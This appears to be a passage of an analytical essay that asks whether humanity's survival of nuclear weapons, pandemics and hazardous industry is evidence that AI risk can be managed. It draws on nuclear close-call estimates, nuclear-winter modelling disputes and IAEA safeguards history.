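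The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, about the same as their estimate of the yearly risk during the Cold War. They thought nuclear escalation was most likely to happen through an accident or a false alarm. In the table, the yearly figures for longer periods are based on the assumption that the risk is constant.

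| Estimate | Event | Chance | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | 1% a year | 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | Median 0.9% a year | 0.9% |
| Wildeford | Any nuclear exchange, 2022 to 2032 | 6% | 0.6% |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
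| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

The highest figure is twenty times the lowest, and all the figures are compatible with 81 years without a nuclear war. Estimates made during a crisis can be far higher. Bunn reports that in 2022 American agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. This estimate is compatible with a low forecast for the whole year, because it covers any nuclear use, however small, and applies only if Crimea was threatened.

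### Luck and robust systems

Even proof that the risk was low would not show whether skill or luck prevented disaster. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study of close calls, defines an outcome as lucky if nobody's control over events explains it. A driver who falls asleep on an empty road and wakes just before a bend has been lucky, even if most drivers in that position wake up in time. By this definition, the U-2 pilot who found his bearings in 1962 because he heard Russian music was lucky, and the officers who compared separate sensors in 1980 were not.

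Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, defines luck in risk management as what happens when precautions fail to stop a danger and something nobody planned stops it instead. Kalanyos adds that this kind of luck, unlike chance, cannot be calculated. That seems too strong, since nobody controls a roulette wheel, yet anyone can work out the odds. But nuclear crises don't repeat under the same conditions, as spins of a wheel do, so a figure like Wildeford's 5 per cent is a guess.

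Several people who held senior posts have also credited luck, including George Lee Butler, the last head of the American Strategic Air Command. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, argued against luck's role in the Cuban missile crisis and changed his mind only later in life. Their testimony matters because they knew how much they had failed to control, though it can't show how often people would be that lucky.

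Defenders of management reply that the system has worked when a check stops a false alarm, however frightening the moment. The best support for this view comes from the figures that Barrett and colleagues used. American staff handled 999 minor alarms from 1977 to 1983. Only six serious alarms occurred in those years, and none reached the stage at which the president has to decide. Luck is a poor explanation for checks that worked so many times.

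The safe endings are also evidence of how dangerous the close calls were. Ten in a row are about eight times as likely if each close call had a 1 per cent chance of ending in war as if each had a 20 per cent chance. According to *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, industry may have 50 to 100 near misses for every crash, and some surveys find several hundred or more. If nuclear close calls are similar, we would expect ten of them to pass without a war. But the industrial ratios come from workplaces where accidents happen and can be counted. Nobody has a ratio for nuclear war, and using an industrial one assumes that nuclear close calls are about as likely to end in disaster as a typical near miss in a factory.

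A bigger problem for the defenders is that false alarms are harder to filter out in a crisis. Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, explained that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and that any two were enough for a confident warning. In a crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce a confident warning. A long record of handling alarms safely in ordinary weeks is therefore good evidence of skill in those conditions, but weaker evidence of skill in a crisis.

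### Hidden close calls and the claim that danger has fallen

All these counts leave out incidents that governments keep secret. A reader of Wildeford's post noticed that six of his ten incidents were mainly American, three were Soviet or Russian, and one involved both countries. The other seven nuclear states had none, which is hard to believe. Scott Sagan, who found several American cases by searching archives, thought he had probably seen only a small fraction of the total.

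More close calls would not necessarily mean a much higher risk of war. Suppose there have been n close calls in 81 years, all of which ended safely. They occur at a rate of n/81 a year, and Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of ending in war. The yearly risk is then

n/81 × 1/(n + 2)

With ten close calls this is 1.0 per cent, and with a hundred it is 1.2 per cent, because each newly discovered incident adds both a danger and a safe ending. The calculation holds only if the hidden cases resemble the known ones. Hidden cases matter more for the question of skill, since ninety more incidents would support the defenders of management if routine checks ended them, but would support Pelopidas if they ended because a plane ran short of fuel.

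Wildeford thinks the danger of accidental war has fallen. The incidents on his list peak in the 1960s and stop in 1995. He credits better warning technology, calmer relations since the Cold War and smaller arsenals. He puts the chance of another incident between 2022 and 2032 at 28 per cent, and of an accidental nuclear exchange at about 2 per cent. Scouras also thinks the risk of war with Russia is lower than it was in the Cold War, although he describes Russia as a renewed threat.

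The lack of publicly known incidents since 1995 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. American documents generally become public after about 25 years, so in 2022 the archives would have been open only up to about 1997. Some incidents become known sooner, as the Norwegian rocket did, but others take much longer, such as the story of the B-59 torpedo, which took forty years. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so outsiders can't check whether better technology has reduced them.

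Conditions have also changed. Another reader argued that China's move towards launching on warning raises the risk by at least half, because a third country could now fire by mistake. That figure is a guess, but the move does seem to raise the risk. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* gave two reasons why it was tempting to see nuclear war as remote: arsenals had shrunk, and neither Russia nor the United States was actively threatening the other. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made the second much weaker. The risk is probably lower than in October 1962, but it's much less clear that it is lower than in 2010.

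### The selection effect

A selection effect also distorts the record. If any nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back must see a past without one, whether the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. On this view, the clean record provides no evidence about the risk.

The selection effect is much weaker if most nuclear wars would leave survivors, because those survivors would know that a war had happened. If one nuclear war in ten would kill everyone, then among worlds where people are still alive, a record without nuclear war is about 2.0 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. The ratio is 2.1 without the selection effect, so correcting for it makes little difference. If half of all nuclear wars would kill everyone, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

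Philosophers also disagree about how to correct for the selection effect, because the fact that anyone is alive to ask about the risk may be some evidence that it was low. Sempere wanted to raise Wildeford's 5 per cent estimate to account for the effect. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* argues that the effect isn't needed to explain the absence of nuclear war, since the ratios of near-misses to accidents in industry would already make it unsurprising.

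### From three technologies to a fourth

The argument from survival needs a second inference, from old technologies to a new one, because even a perfect estimate of the risk of nuclear war would not be an estimate of the risk from AI. In that inference each technology counts as one trial, so the 81 years with nuclear weapons since 1945 count as a single case.

Nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and hazardous industry make three cases, and humanity has survived all three. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next such technology ends in disaster is

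1/(3 + 2) = 1/5

This figure does not support the claim that AI is manageable, since nobody would call a one in five chance of catastrophe managed. It isn't a serious forecast either, because it depends on which technologies are counted. Adding Gates's four milder examples, from cars to pocket calculators, brings the count to seven and lowers the risk to one in nine. A more optimistic starting assumption would also lower the figure, but that optimism would come from the assumption rather than the record. The three trials also aren't over, because people still have the weapons, the pathogens and the factories.

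The selection effect is also strongest here. If failure means extinction, the only record anyone could observe is three successes out of three.

Not all AI companies treat the Cold War as a case of successful management. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to AI. Pruet and colleagues write that even with decades of work by governments and scientists, there were harrowing close calls and "a great degree of luck", and they want to rely less on luck this time. This is a judgement about history rather than new evidence, but it comes from people with an obvious interest in believing that institutions can cope.

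The one-in-five figure applies only if AI belongs with the other three technologies. Someone who thinks a system that can pursue its own goals is a different kind of danger has no cases to count. With no cases, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one in two, which reflects only the starting assumption that every level of risk is equally likely.

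## Whether nuclear war or past pandemics could have ended humanity

The argument from survival first assumes that some earlier technologies could have destroyed humanity. If none of them could have, surviving them shows little about how people would fare against a danger that could.

An extinction-level threat must be able to kill everyone, including people on remote islands and in countries that nobody is attacking. A catastrophe can kill billions without meeting this standard. Nuclear war probably doesn't meet it, though it might, and no natural pandemic has come close.

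### Blast, fire and fallout

In 2022 a group led by Rutgers University researchers published models of six nuclear wars. In the largest, 4,400 weapons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe and directly kill 360 million people, about one in twenty people worldwide. Most other people live too far from any target for the heat and blast to reach them.

Fallout, the radioactive material that drifts down after an explosion, travels further than the blast but kills fewer people. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces an October lecture, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon puts deaths from explosions at up to ten times those from fallout. A 2026 study of a war on the border between Russia and Ukraine, with 100 bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, shows how easily people can misread the danger. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto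 nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, stressed that about 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material would come down in the southern hemisphere, and called this a global health problem. Rambler's *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины* reported that people in distant countries would receive a total dose of at most 0.9 millisieverts, which is well below natural background radiation.

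The 4,400-weapon war would release about 290 times as much energy. If the distant dose rose in proportion, it would be roughly 0.26 sieverts. That would cause many cancers, but it is far below the dose of about 4 sieverts that, received all at once, kills about half of people who go untreated. This estimate is crude because fallout also depends on the design of the bombs and how close to the ground they explode. But it would have to be too low by more than a factor of ten for fallout alone to threaten everyone.

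### Soot, cold and hunger

The greater danger comes from burning cities. Their smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. It rises higher as sunlight heats it, and the ground below becomes colder, darker and drier. Scientists named this effect nuclear winter in the 1980s.

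The Rutgers group started from six amounts of soot, used a climate model to find the effect on temperature, rain and sunlight, and fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. They then estimated how many people each country could feed once stored food had run out. The first five rows of the table describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war that includes the United States and Russia.

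| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

If a nuclear war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, the world's crops would provide around 90 per cent fewer calories in the third and fourth years after the war. Even the 7 per cent fall in the mildest scenario would be larger than any since records began in 1961.

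How many of these people would die depends partly on what governments do. The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and give people half of the grain that now goes to livestock. With up to 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people shared it equally across the world, wasted none at home and ate all the crops now grown for animals, but this would be hard to do after a nuclear war.

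The worst case would be horrifying but would not cause extinction. Of the 6.7 billion people in the model, about a billion survive even if the direct deaths are added to those from hunger. Australia does best because it grows a lot of wheat, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. The Australian result is somewhat fragile because it depends on how the model represents spring wheat and leaves out the refugees the group expected to arrive.

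Soot also damages the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulates wars of different sizes. In the largest, global ozone loss peaks at about 75 per cent, and the ultraviolet index in the tropics passes 35. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. Yet the largest war leads to about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths over 15 years, because the soot blocks so much sunlight at first. The smallest war causes up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century. Skin cancer clearly would not end humanity, but the study did not estimate the harm to crops and wild plants, which could matter much more.

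### How much soot would rise

All of these famine figures depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and no one has observed a modern city burning after a nuclear attack. The study of a war in eastern Europe found average cooling of about 1°C across the northern hemisphere in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in Russia. But Rambler points out that the study's figure of 5 million tonnes of soot came from the India-Pakistan scenario, rather than from an estimate of how much could burn in eastern Europe.

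Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires to estimate the smoke. Their 2018 paper, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, covers a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs the size of the one used on Hiroshima. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. In the simulation, significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years, and there was no nuclear winter.

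Reisner and colleagues also ran the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly in the upper troposphere. The model produced much the same cooling as in earlier studies, so the dispute is about the fires rather than how the climate responds to soot.

Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, sets out the argument that followed. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and his colleagues made three main criticisms:

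- The target was a suburb of Atlanta, with too little fuel for a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising smoke. A firestorm needs about 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and the suburb had less than 1.
- The simulated air was dry. In moist air, water vapour condenses inside the smoke cloud and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher.
- The simulation covered 40 minutes of burning, while the Hiroshima fire lasted for hours.

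The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*. According to Hess, they repeated the simulation with 4 and then 72 grams of fuel, and the soot increased only about twofold and sixfold because the fires ran short of oxygen. They also thought they had overestimated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 by assuming that all the carbon in the fuel became soot. They admitted that their fire was not a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where concrete buildings would collapse into rubble and smoulder. They defended the simulation's short length by arguing that most of the soot that can rise high enough is released early.

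Their answer about fuel is fairly convincing. Their answer about moist air is weaker, and they agreed that it needs more research. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 did send smoke into the stratosphere, but they put up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table. A 2020 study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, combined a weather model of individual fires with a global one. Its results were in between, with climate effects lasting about four years instead of eight to fifteen.

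Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down a result that makes nuclear first strikes look suicidal. University scientists have commitments too, since many hope their work will discourage such strikes, but neither group's motives are evidence of how much flammable material there is in a city like Karachi.

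The Los Alamos paper covers only 100 small bombs, so it isn't enough to determine what a war between the United States and Russia would do. Hess reports that Reisner's later simulations also failed to produce a firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago, this time with a 100-kiloton bomb. If those results are right, the estimate of 150 million tonnes of soot is probably far too high.

### The most uncertain steps

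Congress asked for an independent review of this research, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee assessed how well scientists understand each step from the choice of targets to fires, smoke, and effects on climate, ecosystems and society. It did no modelling of its own and did not say how many people any war would kill.

It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in the effect on food and society. For the fires, the uncertainties include how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns and how much of the smoke is soot. The effect on food and society depends on how people behave. The uncertainty accumulates because errors at one step carry over into the next. But Ross notes that existing studies largely agree on the middle of the chain, where a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere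 causes substantial cooling.

The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the Rutgers group's worst case. The committee also thought countries would be more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. Both points suggest that five billion deaths is close to the worst that today's arsenals could do. Radioactive fallout was outside the committee's remit, so its report doesn't cover every way a nuclear war would kill people.

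### From mass death to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that civilisation can collapse without humans going extinct, because people live all over the world and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Extinction therefore needs a further mechanism that reaches every surviving group. This distinction applies equally to nuclear war.

If a war and its aftermath killed 99 per cent of today's eight billion people, 80 million would be left, and a death toll of 99.99 per cent would still leave 800,000. Humanity would die out only if every group of survivors did, whether they lived by fishing, hunting or eating stored grain. That could happen if the cold outlasted every food supply, if disease or fighting broke up the remaining groups, or if the groups became too small and scattered to have enough children.

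In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined possible catastrophes, including one in which 99.99 per cent of people die. She concluded that extinction would be very unlikely to follow directly. Survivors would inherit tools, books and supplies meant for a much larger population, which would give them time to relearn how to produce food. People have also lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history, in many climates. In separate work on nuclear winter, she estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would put about 30 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, a fifth of the usual worst-case estimate.

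In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about one in 1,000. He counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower. His estimate also depends on how likely a nuclear war is. If the chance of war is 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over the century, his estimate implies that roughly one nuclear war in a hundred would cause an existential catastrophe. At 1 per cent a year, it implies about one in 600. These estimates are careful judgements rather than measurements. Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten, a hundred times higher.

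There are still reasons not to rule out extinction. Toon points to the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, which disrupted the environment in a way physically similar to nuclear war but more extreme, and about 75 per cent of known species died out. The National Academies mention the possibility that spreading snow and ice, which reflect sunlight, could bring lasting ice-age conditions. The food models may also assume more order than there would be. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* raises the concern that even a limited war could bring down food, water, power and trade together. In the 1980s the superpowers had several times as many weapons as exist now, so the danger then may have been worse than today's.

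None of this makes extinction likely. Some mammals and birds survived the asteroid, and humans would also have stored food and know why the sky had gone dark. More weapons would not have meant proportionally more cold, because once there is enough smoke, adding more blocks little additional sunlight. But the models leave out many factors, and these could make things worse.

### The worry about igniting the atmosphere

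Physicists briefly took seriously a much faster way for nuclear weapons to end the world. In the summer of 1942, three years before the first test, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group at Berkeley to study how a bomb might work. Edward Teller, a member of the group, suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy released by fusion heated the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going, the whole atmosphere would burn. Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the bomb project.

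The answer depends on comparing two rates. A hot region of air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation. If the loss is greater than the gain at every temperature the bomb can produce, the reaction dies out:

energy lost per second > energy gained per second

Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found that Teller had underestimated the losses. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out a fuller calculation in the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that the losses exceeded the gains. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complex, lacked good experimental support and deserved more work.

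Bethe considered the question settled well before the test. Compton seems to have been less sure. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, though Bethe denied that anyone had ever calculated such a probability. On the night before the test, Enrico Fermi offered, probably as a joke, to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

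Good physicists can make large mistakes about new reactions. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that it expected to yield about 6 million tons of TNT. The yield was 15 million, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. This error shows that three in a million is a very demanding standard for an untested calculation. It doesn't show that the physicists were reckless in 1945, because the ignition problem was simpler and they had studied it using pessimistic assumptions.

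This is the closest nuclear case to an all-or-nothing first test. If ignition had been possible, no smaller accident would have given a warning, and nobody would have survived to correct the theory. The physicists deserve credit for checking, and their check is an example of management. But humanity's survival is not evidence that they checked well, because the bomb could not ignite the air and a team that had never thought about the problem would have survived too. They were also fortunate that they could answer the question by comparing two rates. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether an advanced AI system will stay under control.

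### Why natural pandemics leave survivors

The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and some historians put the toll higher. In the Americas after 1492, the population fell by perhaps 90 per cent over a century or more. Smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe and Africa caused much of the decline, but war, forced labour and hunger made it far worse. The influenza of 1918 reached nearly the whole world and killed perhaps 50 million people, about 3 per cent of the world's population, though estimates range from about 1 to 5 per cent.

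The first limit on such diseases is the supply of people to infect. An epidemic grows only while each patient infects more than one other person on average. If a patient would infect R people when nobody is immune, and a share s of the population can still catch the disease, the average is R × s. With R = 3, the epidemic starts to shrink once fewer than a third of people can still catch it. It infects many more on the way down. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes evenly, the share who never catch it is the solution of

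s = e^(−R(1 − s))

With R = 3, about 6 per cent of people escape infection, which would be nearly 500 million people today. With R = 10, only about one in 22,000 escapes, or some 360,000 people. A very contagious disease could therefore infect almost everyone, so this limit alone is not very reassuring. But real populations don't mix evenly, and people in remote places have a better chance of escaping infection.

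To end humanity, a disease would also have to kill the people it infects. People differ in their genes and past exposure, so some usually resist a disease that kills others. Smallpox killed about three in ten of those who caught it. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but it hardly ever spreads between people.

In 1918 the naval governor of American Samoa deliberately isolated the territory by keeping ships' passengers out, and it had no influenza deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa, under New Zealand's administration, let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. This contrast is much better evidence that people can manage a danger than the survival of the species is, because Western Samoa shows what happened without the quarantine.

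A disease may also become less deadly as it spreads. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to reduce its rabbit population, the virus killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had taken over, because the rabbits they infected lived longer and had more time to pass them on. The rabbits also became more resistant. But natural selection may do little to make a germ milder if it spreads mostly before its host falls ill, or survives for a long time outside the body.

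Disease has wiped out other species. The two native rats of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, disappeared within about a decade after ships brought black rats carrying a parasite. Biologists attribute the probable extinction of around 90 species of frogs and other amphibians to a skin fungus. The fungus persists in water and on animals that tolerate it, so it can keep killing a species that has become rare. Humans live on every continent, unlike the rats, which lived on one small island, but an infection with an animal reservoir could also keep killing people after they had become rare.

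*Homo sapiens* has lasted about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. The calculation used for the upper bound on nuclear war therefore makes a natural extinction risk above about 0.1 per cent a century hard to believe, at least before correcting for the selection effect. Ord put the risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000 over the next century. But for nearly all of that time nobody knew what caused infection, so survival was due to biology rather than institutions. People who design a pathogen in a laboratory could also combine features that natural selection tends to keep apart.

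### The lethality dilemma

The argument from survival depends on earlier dangers that were deadly enough to resemble an extinction-level AI, yet survivable enough for the record to be informative. Both conditions are hard to meet at once, because surviving a more lethal danger may owe more to luck, while a less lethal one is a weaker comparison with AI.

If any nuclear war would have killed everyone, the selection effect is at its strongest. The close calls are also much more frightening, because humanity's survival may have depended on Arkhipov persuading his submarine's captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

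A more plausible assumption is that one nuclear war in a hundred would kill everyone. With a 1 per cent chance of war each year, the chance of extinction would be one in 10,000 a year, and humanity would have a more than 99 per cent chance of surviving 81 years. Even if nuclear weapons were managed so badly that the chance of war was 10 per cent each year, humanity would have about a 92 per cent chance of surviving that long. On this assumption, humanity's survival is almost no evidence of how well people have managed nuclear weapons.

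An optimist's best reply is to argue from the absence of nuclear war instead of the absence of extinction. This avoids much of the dilemma, because the selection effect is weak for a disaster that leaves survivors. Keeping nuclear weapons unused for 81 years is also a real achievement, whoever deserves the credit. But the record is then evidence only about disasters that leave survivors. It also can't rule out a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which is bad even when survivors can dismantle the weapons afterwards and intolerable when nobody would survive.

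The optimist can also argue that lethality makes people careful. Leaders feared nuclear war because they thought it might end everything, and they would be just as careful with AI if they thought the same. This is plausible even if the fear is mistaken, but people have to share the fear. Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon could do before any other country had one, while informed people still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone.

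Someone might instead deny that AI is an extinction-level threat. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter, a series of uncertain disruptions to global systems, than like an all-or-nothing nuclear war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a reason to take this view seriously, because an AI disaster would also need some way to reach the last survivors. However, a hostile AI system might search for them, unlike cold or hunger. If AI is not an extinction-level threat, the nuclear record is a much fairer comparison. But the optimist would then be answering the fear of extinction with a claim about what AI can do, rather than with humanity's survival of nuclear weapons.

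## How control of fissile material limited the spread of the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than people feared in the 1960s. This limits how many governments could launch one, and is further evidence that dangerous technologies can be managed. The number has stayed small in large part because fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction, is hard to make and fairly hard to hide.

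### Why the material is the bottleneck

The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public since August 1945, when the American government published a general account of its bomb project days after destroying Hiroshima. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secret work to design a bomb from published sources. They took about three years, and the laboratory judged their design credible.

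Making fissile material is much harder than designing a bomb. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money on plants to produce the material, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also calls getting the material the hardest step. Uranium ore is fairly common, but a country must either enrich the uranium, raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel. Both routes need costly plants, unusual equipment and trained staff. Satellites can photograph the plants, intelligence agencies can watch for purchases of the equipment, and inspectors can use instruments to identify the material by its radiation.

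Nuclear power makes fissile material harder to control, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. Banning the plants would have meant giving up much of the nuclear industry. Governments instead allowed them and sent inspectors to check where the material went.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept them on all their nuclear material. The IAEA's work has roughly six parts:

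1. Declaration. The government reports what nuclear material it has and where, and hands over the designs of its nuclear plants. Lying is risky because a detailed lie has to fit every other record. Syria claimed to have bought a mineral to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration.
2. Material accounting. Each plant keeps books on its nuclear material, much as a bank does with cash.
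3. Seals and cameras. Inspectors close containers with seals that show tampering, or leave cameras watching them. If nobody has touched a container, the last count still holds.
4. Inspection. Inspectors count items, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. Some visits come at random times.
5. Environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of nuclear material that the declaration doesn't explain.
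6. Satellite images and other information. Analysts look for buildings and activities that the government has not declared.

Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they rely on random samples. Suppose a government has taken a little material from 10 of 100 containers. If inspectors carefully measure 20 containers chosen at random, they have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. Baker puts the IAEA's target chance of detection for the most sensitive material at 90 to 95 per cent.

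Inspectors use a unit called the "significant quantity". *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the official definition as the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics cited by Baker think these figures are too high.

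The detection deadline depends on how close the material is to being usable in a bomb. A glossary published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, gives the IAEA's goals as one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months if they are still in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the goals make the sensibly cautious assumption that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. But a one-month deadline is not much help if the country can turn the material into a bomb in three weeks, or if other governments take a year to agree on a response.

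Accounting has a further weakness at large plants. Inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

and the answer is never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Seals, cameras and inspectors on site have to make up for what the books can't show.

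The system costs little for what it does. Baker puts the IAEA's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that in 2025 the agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and checked over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility.

### Kennedy's forecast and the count today

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970, and to fifteen or twenty by 1975. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, quotes a second answer in which Kennedy raised the possible number to 25. By 1975 there were six, or seven with India, which had tested a device the year before.

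SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) still counts nine nuclear-armed states, with an estimated 12,187 warheads in total. The large gap between Kennedy's figure of 25 and the actual nine doesn't measure what safeguards achieved, because Kennedy was describing a possibility. He was also arguing for a treaty to limit nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger.

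South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and then helped inspectors verify this. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan stopped work that could have led to a bomb.

### Where verification failed

Iraq nearly built a bomb while it was an NPT member with inspectors in the country. Part of its secret programme ran in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting. Inspection agreements then covered only the sites that governments declared, and outsiders learned how far Iraq had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Rafael Grossi, now the IAEA's director general, later said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". The IAEA responded to the discovery with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors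 go to many more places, including undeclared sites.

Safeguards can detect violations, but other governments have to act on them. Soon after inspectors arrived in North Korea in 1992, they found that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it may now have around 60 warheads.

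The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan exposed a different gap, because inspectors who track uranium can't detect the copying of designs. In the 1970s he took designs for enrichment centrifuges from a job in the Netherlands, and he later ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Western intelligence agencies penetrated the network, and in October 2003 officials seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December. It had bought a weapon design but was still far from having the fissile material to build it.

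Baker compared how the main kinds of nuclear verification have performed, including the American-Russian missile treaties and the bans on nuclear tests:

| System | Known record |
|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards without the Additional Protocol | No country diverted a significant quantity from a declared site, but inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | No major failure |
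| Inspections under three American-Russian missile treaties | One serious alleged violation, a banned Russian missile, which the United States detected |
| Worldwide sensors for nuclear tests | Detected all six North Korean tests |

The strongest system of each type has had no known major failure, but few countries have tested these systems. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that pursued nuclear weapons while the Additional Protocol applied. Inspectors found uranium particles at undeclared sites there, but one success in one trial is weak evidence. The American accusation about the missile also came roughly five years after Russia began developing it, though apparently before Russia had gained much from it.

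Baker also finds that no country has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the NPT, although seven non-nuclear members tried. This is true but slightly overstates the treaty's success, because North Korea separated its undeclared plutonium while it was a member and left before testing a bomb.

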